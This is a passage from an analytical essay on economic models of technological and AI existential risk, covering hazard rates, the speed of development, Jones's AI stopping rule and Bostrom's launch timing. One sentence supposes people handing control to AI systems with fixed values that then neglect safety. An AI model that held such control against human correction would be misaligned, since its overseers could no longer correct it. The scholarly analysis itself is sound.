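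The same reasoning holds when technology gets more dangerous before it gets safer, although people living through the change might not believe it. For example, technology might pass through three stages with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent a year, followed by practically no risk. Each stage would last 100 years at normal speed and 50 years at double speed.

| Years from now | Chance of surviving so far, normal speed | Chance of surviving so far, double speed |
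|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 90% | 82% |
| 150 | 78% | 78% |
| 300 or more | 61% | 78% |

After a century, the faster civilisation has taken more risk, and critics can point out that its hazard rate tripled early. But it has already passed through the most dangerous stage, which the slower civilisation is about to enter.

If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain however fast technology advances, though acceleration can make it happen sooner. A civilisation that stayed at a hazard rate of 0.01 per cent a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that advanced quickly to a stage where the rate was permanently 1 per cent would last about a century after reaching it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that people concerned mainly with the near future may have good reason to slow technology down.

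A permanent acceleration in technological growth can sometimes make survival possible where it was impossible before. Suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology. The hazard rate then falls too slowly for cumulative risk to level off if technology grows linearly, but fast enough if technology grows with the square of time.

Setbacks add risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisation and biological dangers again. A short boom followed by a return to the old path also adds risk if it briefly takes the world to a more dangerous level without getting it past that level sooner.

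This argument is almost purely arithmetic, and I think it is correct within its limits. It assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together, and it gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, accelerating it on this argument alone would mean acting on a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

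### How wealth could make a civilisation safer

In many countries, pollution rose as people industrialised and fell once they were rich enough to care about clean air. Economists call this an environmental Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets. In 2020, Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk might follow the same pattern, which would be a reason for hope. His article "Securing Posterity", in *Works in Progress*, explains that people today will give up much more to prevent a death than people did a century ago, because they are richer and value life more.

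The later model with Trammell has two variables. *A* is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they spent nothing on safety. *x* is the fraction of this that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but dangerous technologies. The hazard rate is

*δ* = *k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

where *k* is a constant, *α* measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and *β* measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate as long as people go on consuming everything. If they keep their old standard of living and spend the whole gain on safety, *x* falls to one half and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it falls by half.

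Such a sacrifice reduces the danger only if *β* is larger than *α*. Otherwise, people can lower the hazard rate below its old level only by becoming poorer than they were, and catastrophe becomes unavoidable unless consumption falls to nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard a fall to zero consumption as another way of destroying civilisation.

A planner chooses *x* to get the most welfare over time, counting future welfare for less than present welfare. At first people are poor, an additional unit of consumption is worth a lot to them, and the planner spends nothing on safety. The hazard rate rises with technology. Later, the planner balances the welfare lost by consuming 1 per cent less against the value of the resulting safety:

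*C*^(1 − *γ*) = *β* × *δ* × *v*

Here *C* is consumption, *v* is the value of civilisation's future, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Rearranging the equation gives *δ* = *C*^(1 − *γ*) / (*β* × *v*). If *γ* is greater than 1, welfare has an upper limit, so *v* eventually stops growing. From then on the hazard rate depends only on consumption. If *γ* is 1.5, the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the square root of consumption, so it halves whenever consumption quadruples.

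Long-term survival is possible in this model only if *γ* is greater than 1. If *γ* is 1, the hazard rate falls in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow for long-term survival. If it is less than 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant above zero, because people always find further consumption worth a little more danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that put *γ* above 1.

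Their simulation uses a *γ* of 1.5, an *α* of 1, a *β* of 2 and technological growth of 2 per cent a year. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate reaches 0.1 per cent a year today, peaks at about 0.18 per cent some 25 years from now, and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

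Another reason for speed in the model is that people who expect faster growth value the future more, so they are willing to give up more today to protect it.

In this model, people give up most of their potential consumption for safety. Two hundred years after the peak, potential consumption has grown about 55-fold, but people consume less than a tenth of it. They are still more than four times richer than at the peak, so the sacrifice isn't absurd, but a society that made it would regulate technology far more severely than any modern state does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth reduces risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

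### When safety runs on its own clock

Acceleration can also be fatal, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner show with an example of their own. Suppose that the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a safety factor that improves with the calendar and takes no account of how advanced technology is:

*δ* = *A* × 1 / (1 + *t*)²

where *t* is time. If technology grows more slowly than in a straight line, cumulative risk is finite. If it grows faster than that, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of long-term survival is zero.

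As a numerical example, we can measure time in centuries and scale the formula so that the hazard rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year. Technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5 in the slow case and as (1 + *t*)^1.5 in the fast case.

| Time from now | Chance of survival, slow technology | Chance of survival, fast technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 87% | 63% |
| 10,000 years | 84% | 16% |
| 100,000 years | 82% | 0.2% |
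| Indefinitely | 82% | 0% |

The hazard rate falls in both cases, but not quickly enough in the fast case, where people who saw it decline century after century might mistakenly think they were safe.

The dispute about speed is therefore largely about what determines how quickly safety improves. Vaccines and disease detection are technologies, so faster technological progress in general should bring them sooner too. But treaties, trust between governments and experience with new machines may take just as long however fast technology advances. As *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) notes, introducing a technology slowly gives people time to write laws and policies as well as find technical solutions.

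In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which applies the same kind of model to artificial intelligence, safety needs calendar time. A developer who devotes a fixed share of computing power to safety research gains knowledge at a constant rate per month, however fast the systems improve. The baseline scenario has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe (a cumulative hazard of 1.39), based on assumptions rather than measurements. An additional year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level by 0.36. If that year came before any of the danger, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 39 per cent, plus whatever risk accumulated during the year.

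Nobody knows whether a year of safety research achieves that much. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats how productive this research is as the central unknown. If it is unproductive, waiting increases exposure to the danger and adds little protection, as in the simple model of a fixed path.

A civilisation that stopped developing technology could still become safer, because people could go on improving their treaties, safeguards and habits for centuries without inventing anything. The claim that stagnation makes catastrophe inevitable assumes instead that the hazard rate would stay the same year after year. If these improvements lowered the hazard rate quickly enough, the civilisation could survive even if it never resumed development. However, the halt would have to work everywhere and for ever, and institutions might not improve during it.

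### When the danger comes from moving

Everything so far concerns state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add transition risk, which comes from development, by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of development raised to a power *ζ*. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^*ζ* but halves the number of years the same development takes, so it multiplies the total hazard by 2^(*ζ* − 1).

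If *ζ* is 1, speed doesn't change the cumulative transition risk, just as playing a fixed number of rounds of Russian roulette faster doesn't change the risk of dying. If *ζ* is 2, doubling the speed raises a cumulative risk of 0.1 to 0.2. This could happen if developers rushed into each experiment before they had learned from the last one. If *ζ* is 0.5, doubling the speed lowers the same risk from 0.1 to about 0.07, perhaps because the same precautions can cover many experiments at once.

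A civilisation can avoid transition risk by halting technological development permanently, but not by slowing it down, because it would still carry out every dangerous experiment eventually.

Careful policy can raise the limit on *ζ* below which acceleration lowers transition risk. Once the planner in the model starts making sacrifices for safety, the limit is 1 + *β* / (*γ* − 1), which is 5 instead of 1 with the simulation's parameters. The limit rises because a single year's sacrifice protects against everything developers do in that year. For instance, monitoring sewage for new pathogens reduces the danger from ten laboratories as well as from one. But each laboratory also needs its own protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the savings.

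When a civilisation faces both state risk and transition risk, there can be a best speed. Suppose it is crossing a dangerous stretch of technology that ends in safety. At today's speed, the crossing carries a state risk of 0.2 and a transition risk of 0.05, and *ζ* is 2.

| Speed compared with today | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent halt | grows without limit | 0 | 0% |
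| Half | 0.4 | 0.025 | 65% |
| The same | 0.2 | 0.05 | 78% |
| Double | 0.1 | 0.1 | 82% |
| Eight times | 0.025 | 0.4 | 65% |

Double speed is the safest choice here. This kind of optimum is the main result of the revised paper of December 2025, in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate of technology is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster development would increase both consumption and safety up to that rate, and beyond it people would have to trade one against the other.

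This is a limit on how fast technology advances, whereas the devastation, net-harm and capability thresholds are limits on how advanced it becomes. A civilisation could exceed the safest speed while its technology was still primitive, or stay below it and reach very advanced technology safely. It might also need to slow down for one dangerous stretch and speed up through the next.

The safest speed is typically positive, but it may be slower than today's. If the transition risk in the example were 0.8 at today's speed instead of 0.05, the safest speed would be half of today's, and slowing down to it would raise the chance of survival from 37 to 45 per cent. The result therefore counts against permanent stagnation, but to judge whether current development is too fast, we would need to know how large the two kinds of risk are and how strongly transition risk depends on speed.

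Web Smith goes further in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, claiming that where danger already exists, slowing technological progress usually increases the total risk. But he also quotes a passage from the revised paper saying that the safest rate of progress may be finite when faster experimentation raises the hazard more than proportionally. If progress were faster than that rate, slowing down would reduce the risk.

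### Is the time of perils more than a hope?

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it properly. Much depends on whether the danger will later fall. Suppose that the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year and we can halve it for the next century. If it then returns to 0.1 per cent for ever, halving it adds about 49 years to humanity's expected lifetime. If it instead falls to the natural rate after that century, halving it adds at least 40,000 years. Reducing a high risk today is therefore enormously valuable only if a long, safe future is likely to follow.

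Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely agree with the complaint. In their slides, they call the time of perils "a claim defended surprisingly little, for its importance", and they offer their economic model as a defence of it.

Thorstad considered the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but Aschenbrenner's 2020 version did not convince him. According to a forum summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he objected that the model made existential risk depend on how much people consume, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Cutting consumption would not make a rich society safer from a laboratory-made pathogen.

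In the later model the hazard rate depends directly on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this meets the objection, but I think it meets only part of it. Society still becomes safer by giving up consumption, and this works only if *β* is larger than *α*. That condition may hold for nuclear arsenals, which governments can guard or dismantle at some expense. It less obviously holds for dangerous knowledge, which may be cheap to copy and very expensive to contain. Nobody has measured either number for existential risk, and both could change as technology advances. Aschenbrenner warned in 2020 that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if the danger grew strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminished rapidly.

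The model also assumes a planner who acts for all of humanity. In reality, governments and companies make the decisions, and they bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. In a rough calculation with the simulation's parameters, if the planner counts only a tenth of the value of humanity's future, the hazard rate peaks about 80 years later and around five times as high. The chance of surviving indefinitely falls from 65 per cent to about 10 per cent. Wealth still makes the world safer eventually, but most civilisations that behaved this way would not survive long enough to benefit.

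Actual spending on safety gives some idea of how far we are from an ideal planner. Ord estimated that people spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly underestimates the relevant sacrifices, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and much of the spending on smaller disasters. But they also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little even by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without giving special weight to future generations.

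*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds two reasons the risk might not fall after rising. Countries might fail to coordinate, or people might hand control to powerful AI systems whose values had become fixed before anyone realised that rising consumption was dangerous. In the second case, growing wealth would not lead to more spending on safety, because those who controlled it would not see the need.

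Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that slowing technology can reduce cumulative risk only if policy fails severely and for long enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. This seems too strong. In their own section on transition risk, they allow that acceleration can be harmful even under good policy, and some parts of safety may take time that even wise governments can't shorten. Richer societies will plausibly demand more safety, as they have with pollution control, but people had many chances to see the damage from pollution and respond, which they would not have with an existential catastrophe.

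### Does progress bring the end closer?

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord asks whether faster progress would make a civilisation's history better, even if the civilisation cannot last for ever. He distinguishes between an end that comes on a fixed date, whatever people do, and an end that progress itself brings about. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* calls the first kind exogenous and the second endogenous. The death of the universe would be an exogenous end, while an end caused by a lethal invention would be endogenous.

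A hypothetical civilisation lasts five years. Its quality of life is 1 in the first year and rises by 1 each year, so the total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. If a burst of progress let it skip level 1 and start at 2, the effect on the total would depend on what ends the civilisation. If it still ended after five years, the total would rise to 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20, because a year at level 6 would replace the year at level 1. If it was ended by an invention that people make once they have completed level 5, the total would fall to 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14, because the year at level 1 would be lost and nothing would replace it.

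The usual case for progress therefore tacitly assumes that progress won't change when humanity ends. Economists rarely notice this assumption because they normally discount the distant future so heavily that the end date hardly matters.

The essay replies that we should bet on an exogenous end, meaning one caused from outside the civilisation. Civilisations that destroy themselves probably do so early, before they have spread widely or learned to govern themselves well, so their histories are worth less. Even if both kinds of end are equally likely, most of the value at stake lies in the histories that end for outside reasons. The essay concedes that this argument fails if endogenous (self-inflicted) ends are much more likely, for example 15 times as likely when histories with exogenous ends are only 10 times as valuable.

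But the case for acceleration depends on how much the value of a history changes when progress comes sooner, not on its total value. In the example, acceleration gains 5 if the end is exogenous and loses 1 if it is endogenous, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an exogenous end is above one in six. If the last years are vastly better than the present, a much smaller chance is enough. This calculation assumes that acceleration does not change which kind of end is likely. The models of state and transition risk address whether it does.

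Ord's argument fills a gap in the simple model of a fixed path. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's measure of success, the chance of surviving indefinitely, is zero however fast technology advances. People would still have good reason to care about the speed, because if technology determines when catastrophe happens, slower progress gives them more years before it.

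## How much risk would the benefits of a technology justify?

To find a net-harm threshold, we have to measure a technology's benefits and its risk of catastrophe in the same units. Economists usually convert them by asking how much income people would give up for a longer or safer life. The economist Charles Jones applies this method to artificial intelligence in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI system that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but might kill everyone in any year that people use it. He asks when people should switch it off.

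### A stopping rule

Policymakers in the United States value a life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per remaining year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times as much as a year of average consumption. Jones calls this ratio *v*.

He starts with logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If people use the AI for *T* years and consumption grows at a rate *g*, welfare rises from *v* to *v* + *gT*. If the risk is *d* a year, the chance of surviving all *T* years is *e*^(−*dT*). The best *T* is the one that maximises

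*e*^(−*dT*) × (*v* + *gT*)

An additional year of use adds *g* to welfare, but it also brings a chance *d* of losing everything, which by then is worth *v* + *gT*. People should therefore continue until the expected loss equals the gain:

*d* × (*v* + *gT*) = *g*, or *v* + *gT* = *g*/*d*

With *v* = 6, annual growth of 10 per cent and an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent, this becomes 6 + 0.1*T* = 10, so *T* is 40 years. Over that time, consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 33 per cent. Jones reports the same figures.

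| Years of use | Consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 6.00 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 10% | 6.33 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 18% | 6.55 |
| 40 | 55 | 33% | 6.70 |
| 60 | 403 | 45% | 6.59 |
| 95 | about 13,000 | 61% | 5.99 |

In the table, the net-harm threshold is at 40 years. Each year of use after that lowers expected welfare, which falls below its level without the AI after about 95 years in total. Using the AI for 40 years raises expected welfare by only 12 per cent and carries a one in three chance of extinction. Stopping after 20 years would give people almost four fifths of that increase.

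If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent, *g*/*d* is 5, which is less than 6, so people should never switch the AI on. The best number of years to run it falls from 40 at a risk of 1 per cent a year to 20 at 1.25 per cent, and reaches zero at a risk of *g*/*v*, or about 1.7 per cent. Jones describes his two risk figures as "completely made up", and nobody can estimate the real figure precisely enough to tell 1 per cent from 2.

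### When extra consumption matters less

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so enough consumption can make up for almost any risk. Many economists think the value of extra consumption falls faster than logarithmic utility implies. The number *γ*, which also appears in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, measures how fast it falls, and is 1 for logarithmic utility.

If *γ* is 2 and *v* is 6, welfare at consumption *c* is 7 − 1/*c*, where today's consumption counts as 1. Welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, people should use the AI for 4.5 years instead of 40. In that time their consumption rises by 57 per cent, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If *γ* is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 per cent. The value of *γ* does not affect whether they should start,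 because the risk limit of 1.7 per cent a year depends only on how they value life and growth today.

Jones also considers a transition risk, which everyone faces once when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting for each of four possible benefits.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
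|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than unlimited wealth does, because additional years do not lose value as people get richer. In this model, halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones also discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, so the future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of present welfare at the original death rate and 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years, at the lower one. People could therefore accept a 25 per cent risk of extinction even if they became no richer, because three quarters of 67 is about 50.

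These models leave out the possibility of making the AI safer first. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until people cannot reduce the risk any further before applying calculations like his. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause and economic growth that would happen without AI, both of which make immediate use less attractive. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

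### Paying to make the technology safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much is worth spending to reduce the danger. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent.

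In his main example, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. This counts only the interests of people alive today. If they also care about one future generation of the same size, they should spend 29.5 per cent.

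The result of this example depends on how well the spending works. The first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If safety work were a fifth as effective, that dollar would buy only 60 cents' worth, and spending nothing would be best. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1 per cent in about two thirds.

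He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. If *γ* is 2 and AI brings only faster growth, a risk of 5 per cent is just above the acceptable limit. If AI also halves the death rate, even 10 per cent is well below the limit. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to go ahead if they expect different benefits.

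### Waiting for a safer operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument about longer lives much further. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent system might cure ageing. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years on average, instead of 40. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone increases average life expectancy if

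(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Suppose a technology would either kill people immediately or raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Developing it would increase the number of years they could expect to live if the risk of death were below 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the technology raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

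The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting, so Bostrom also looks for the best time to launch. Safety research lowers the risk at a rate *r*, while people die at a rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. Rearranging his formula shows that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year, the formula gives these results:

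| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Launch when the risk is | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if the risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, launching at a very high risk is best when safety research is slow, because waiting achieves little and people keep dying. When research is fast, it is better to wait until the risk is low, which does not take long. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes possible, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before deploying it.

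In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he says in a preface to the forum version that judging which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors.

The surgery comparison is also imperfect because a patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only their own life, while whoever launches a superintelligent system also risks the lives of everyone who would have preferred to wait.

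### One more year of science

Jones and Bostrom consider a single powerful technology. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether scientific progress as a whole still does more good than harm. He compares a world where science continues as usual with one where it stops for a year. The pause leaves later generations slightly poorer and shorter-lived, but it also delays by a year the start of a period in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses. Clancy calls this period the "time of perils", using the term more narrowly than Ord does.

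He introduces the calculation with a family. A child will be born just as the dangerous period begins and will later have a child of their own. Each life has a total value of *U*, and engineered pandemics add a probability *d* of dying each year. One more year of science brings one more dangerous year, which costs the family 2*dU*, because the grandchild will never be born if the child dies. Scientific discoveries take a long time to reach most people, so only the grandchild benefits. If *x* is the proportional gain in lifetime welfare from higher income and *y* is the gain from better health, science is worth continuing when

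2*dU* < (*x* + *y*)*U*

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25 per cent. He values a year of healthy life at 2 on a scale where 1 per cent more income adds about 0.01, so *x* is 0.0025/2, or 0.125 per cent. Before the pandemic, life expectancy was rising by about 0.34 years annually, and he attributes 56 per cent of this to science. A year of science therefore adds about 0.19 years to a life of 72.8 years, so *y* is about 0.26 per cent. The break-even value of *d* is half the sum of *x* and *y*, or about 0.2 per cent a year. In his more detailed models, it is between about 0.12 and 0.15 per cent.

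To estimate the actual danger, Clancy uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated long-term risks and made forecasts. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were specialists in the risks. The first three rows of the table give the median forecasts after the two groups had debated each other. The last two rows give his estimates, based on these and other forecasts, of how much the risk rises once the dangerous period begins in about 2037 or 2038.

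| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| The same by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| The same by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Added risk of death for each person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Added risk of human extinction per year | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

The experts' forecasts imply that engineered pandemics would kill as many additional people as Covid-19 did in 2021 about once every two and a half years, compared with about once every 48 years under the superforecasters' forecasts. If none of these pandemics can end civilisation, science passes the test on either view, because the break-even risk of 0.12 per cent is about three times the experts' figure and nearly 60 times the superforecasters'.

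Extinction risk changes the result because extinction threatens everyone who might live later. In one version of the model that uses the experts' forecasts, accelerating science does more harm than good if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Clancy puts the experts' extinction risk at 140 times the superforecasters', so simple scaling suggests that this figure would rise to at least 14,000 years with the superforecasters' forecasts. Even with those lower forecasts, a reader who hopes humanity will last for millions of years could still conclude that science has passed its net-harm threshold.

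That conclusion assumes that the danger lasts as long as civilisation stays roughly as it is. If further science would end the danger, delaying science would also prolong the danger.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters but treats both sets of forecasts as uncertain. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, and no one has a long record of predicting events decades ahead. He also expects AI to make biological research easier for people without specialist training, so the danger may grow faster than the forecasters expected.

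### Future people and other people's risks

Giving priority to future generations can lower the acceptable risk by a factor of ten. If safety research lowers the risk from AI by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when the risk has fallen to 19 per cent, because 2.5 per cent of people die each year of waiting. These deaths do not threaten humanity's survival, so someone who cares only about its long-term survival would replace the 2.5 per cent with the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from other causes. If that risk is 0.2 per cent and a successful launch removes it, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to 1.9 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, this takes about 31 years instead of nine.

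Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found the same kind of conflict. A risk of a few per cent could be reasonable for humanity to take, but selfish people who wanted to survive should accept more. Better safety techniques might therefore fail to reduce existential risk if they encourage such people to launch AGI sooner.

Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether the technology lengthens lives. In Jones's model, if AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the limit falls towards zero as people stop discounting the future. If AI also halves the death rate, less discounting can raise the limit to 91 per cent, even when *γ* is 3, because all later generations would live longer and a constant birth rate would make the population larger. In a simpler example where nobody discounts the future, doubling everyone's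 lifespan justifies a 50 per cent risk of extinction.

This result is misleading because it ignores the possibility of lengthening lives later. Suppose that humanity will last for 10,000 more centuries and could double lifespans either now, using a dangerous AI, or safely a century later. If a century of present lives counts as 1 and a century of doubled lives as 2, acting now gives a total of 20,000 and waiting gives 19,999. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 in 20,000, or 0.005 per cent, instead of 50 per cent. Bostrom recognises that a treatment for ageing developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer delay, but he does not estimate how likely such a treatment is.

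Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that a government acting on the interests of every future generation would have to reduce existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think democratic governments therefore can't use this standard as a guide, so they argue for more spending on reducing the risk using ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

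Discounting can move the threshold in either direction, depending on whether the benefits or the dangers come first. In Bostrom's simplest model, most of the benefit lies centuries ahead, so a discount rate of 3 per cent a year lowers the acceptable risk from 97 to 44 per cent. Clancy discounts by 2 per cent a year because he expects the world to change too much at some point for past trends to remain a guide. In his model, a higher discount rate strengthens the case for pausing science because the danger may arrive before the benefits, since a virus made in one country spreads quickly and new medicines take decades to reach everyone.

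People also differ in how much they stand to lose. The first table below shows Jones's starting limit, *g*/*v*, for people with different levels of consumption, assuming *γ* is 2 and they otherwise have the same preferences.

| Consumption compared with the American average | Value of a year of life, in years of own consumption | Highest annual risk worth taking for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | 4% |
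| Average | 6 | 1.7% |
| Double | 13 | 0.8% |

Age has a similar effect in Bostrom's model. When safety research lowers the risk by 10 per cent a year, a person with 10 years left to live should want to launch at a risk of 48 per cent, but a person with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 per cent.

| Expected years of life left | Launch when the risk is |
|---|---|
| 10 | 48% |
| 40 | 19% |
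| 60 | 13% |

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But the people who decide may want to hurry for their own gain. If a developer's own consumption would grow by 20 per cent a year instead of 10, the annual risk worth taking for them under the same rule rises from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent, even though no one else benefits any more than before.

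The threshold also depends on which benefits people count. About two thirds of the benefit in Clancy's family example comes from better health. If he counted only income, the break-even risk would fall from about 0.2 to 0.06 per cent a year, only a little above the experts' figure for ordinary deaths.

### Tools that defeat their own purpose

A technology could also pass a net-harm threshold without any risk of catastrophe. In *Tools for Conviviality*, the social critic Ivan Illich (1973) argued that this happens to tools in general, and he counted institutions such as schools and hospitals as tools. He wrote that a tool serves its purpose well after a first "watershed", but starts to produce the opposite after a second. His examples, according to Thistlebridge Library's summary of the book, include schools that prevent learning, hospitals that create illness and transport systems that immobilise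 people. C4SS's *The Thought of Ivan Illich* discusses this reversal as "counterproductivity".

The benefit of a tool is easiest to measure when the tool has one clear purpose. Suppose traffic in a town moves at 60 kilometres an hour when the roads are almost empty, slows steadily as cars join, and stops at 1,000 cars.

| Cars on the road | Speed (km/h) | Total distance covered per hour (km) |
|---|---|---|
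| 250 | 45 | 11,250 |
| 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| 750 | 15 | 11,250 |

Up to 500 cars, each additional car increases the total distance that people in this town travel. Beyond 500, each additional car slows the others so much that the total falls, so the town's net-harm threshold for cars is 500. The number of cars can keep growing past the threshold because each driver may still travel faster by car than on foot.

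A fuller measure would include the time people spend working to pay for their cars. Someone who drives 12,000 kilometres a year in 300 hours averages 40 kilometres an hour. If they also work 500 hours to pay for the car, the average falls to 15 kilometres an hour, which a cyclist can match.

The figures are less favourable to Illich on medicine, his main example. Clancy estimates that life expectancy rose by about four months a year for several decades, which counts against the claim that modern medicine as a whole makes people sicker. Some kinds of treatment could still do so, because average life expectancy can keep rising while the latest additions to a health system do more harm than good. Researchers would have to test those additions separately.

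Other parts of Illich's claim are harder to measure because they concern people's freedom. He wanted "convivial tools", which anyone can use as often or as seldom as they like, for their own purposes. A bicycle is such a tool, but a motorway network is not. He also worried about "radical monopoly", where one kind of product crowds out the alternatives, as when a town built for cars becomes impossible to cross on foot. Its residents might travel further than ever and still be worse off, depending on how much they value being able to walk. Jones can estimate the value of life from what people give up for safety, but there is no standard figure for the freedom to do without a technology.

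## Can a dangerous threshold be recognised before it is crossed?

A limit on acceptable risk is useful only if people can estimate the risk in time. They can calculate it from known science, infer it from past survival, identify dangerous technologies before anyone invents them, or measure what new systems can do. They can also ask forecasters, as in the tournament Clancy used.

### Two calculations about bombs

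In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the first atomic bomb, realised that an explosion would make the surrounding air hotter than anything in Earth's history. As Bostrom recounts, Teller feared that nuclei in the air or water might start to fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction spreading. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations to check whether this could happen.

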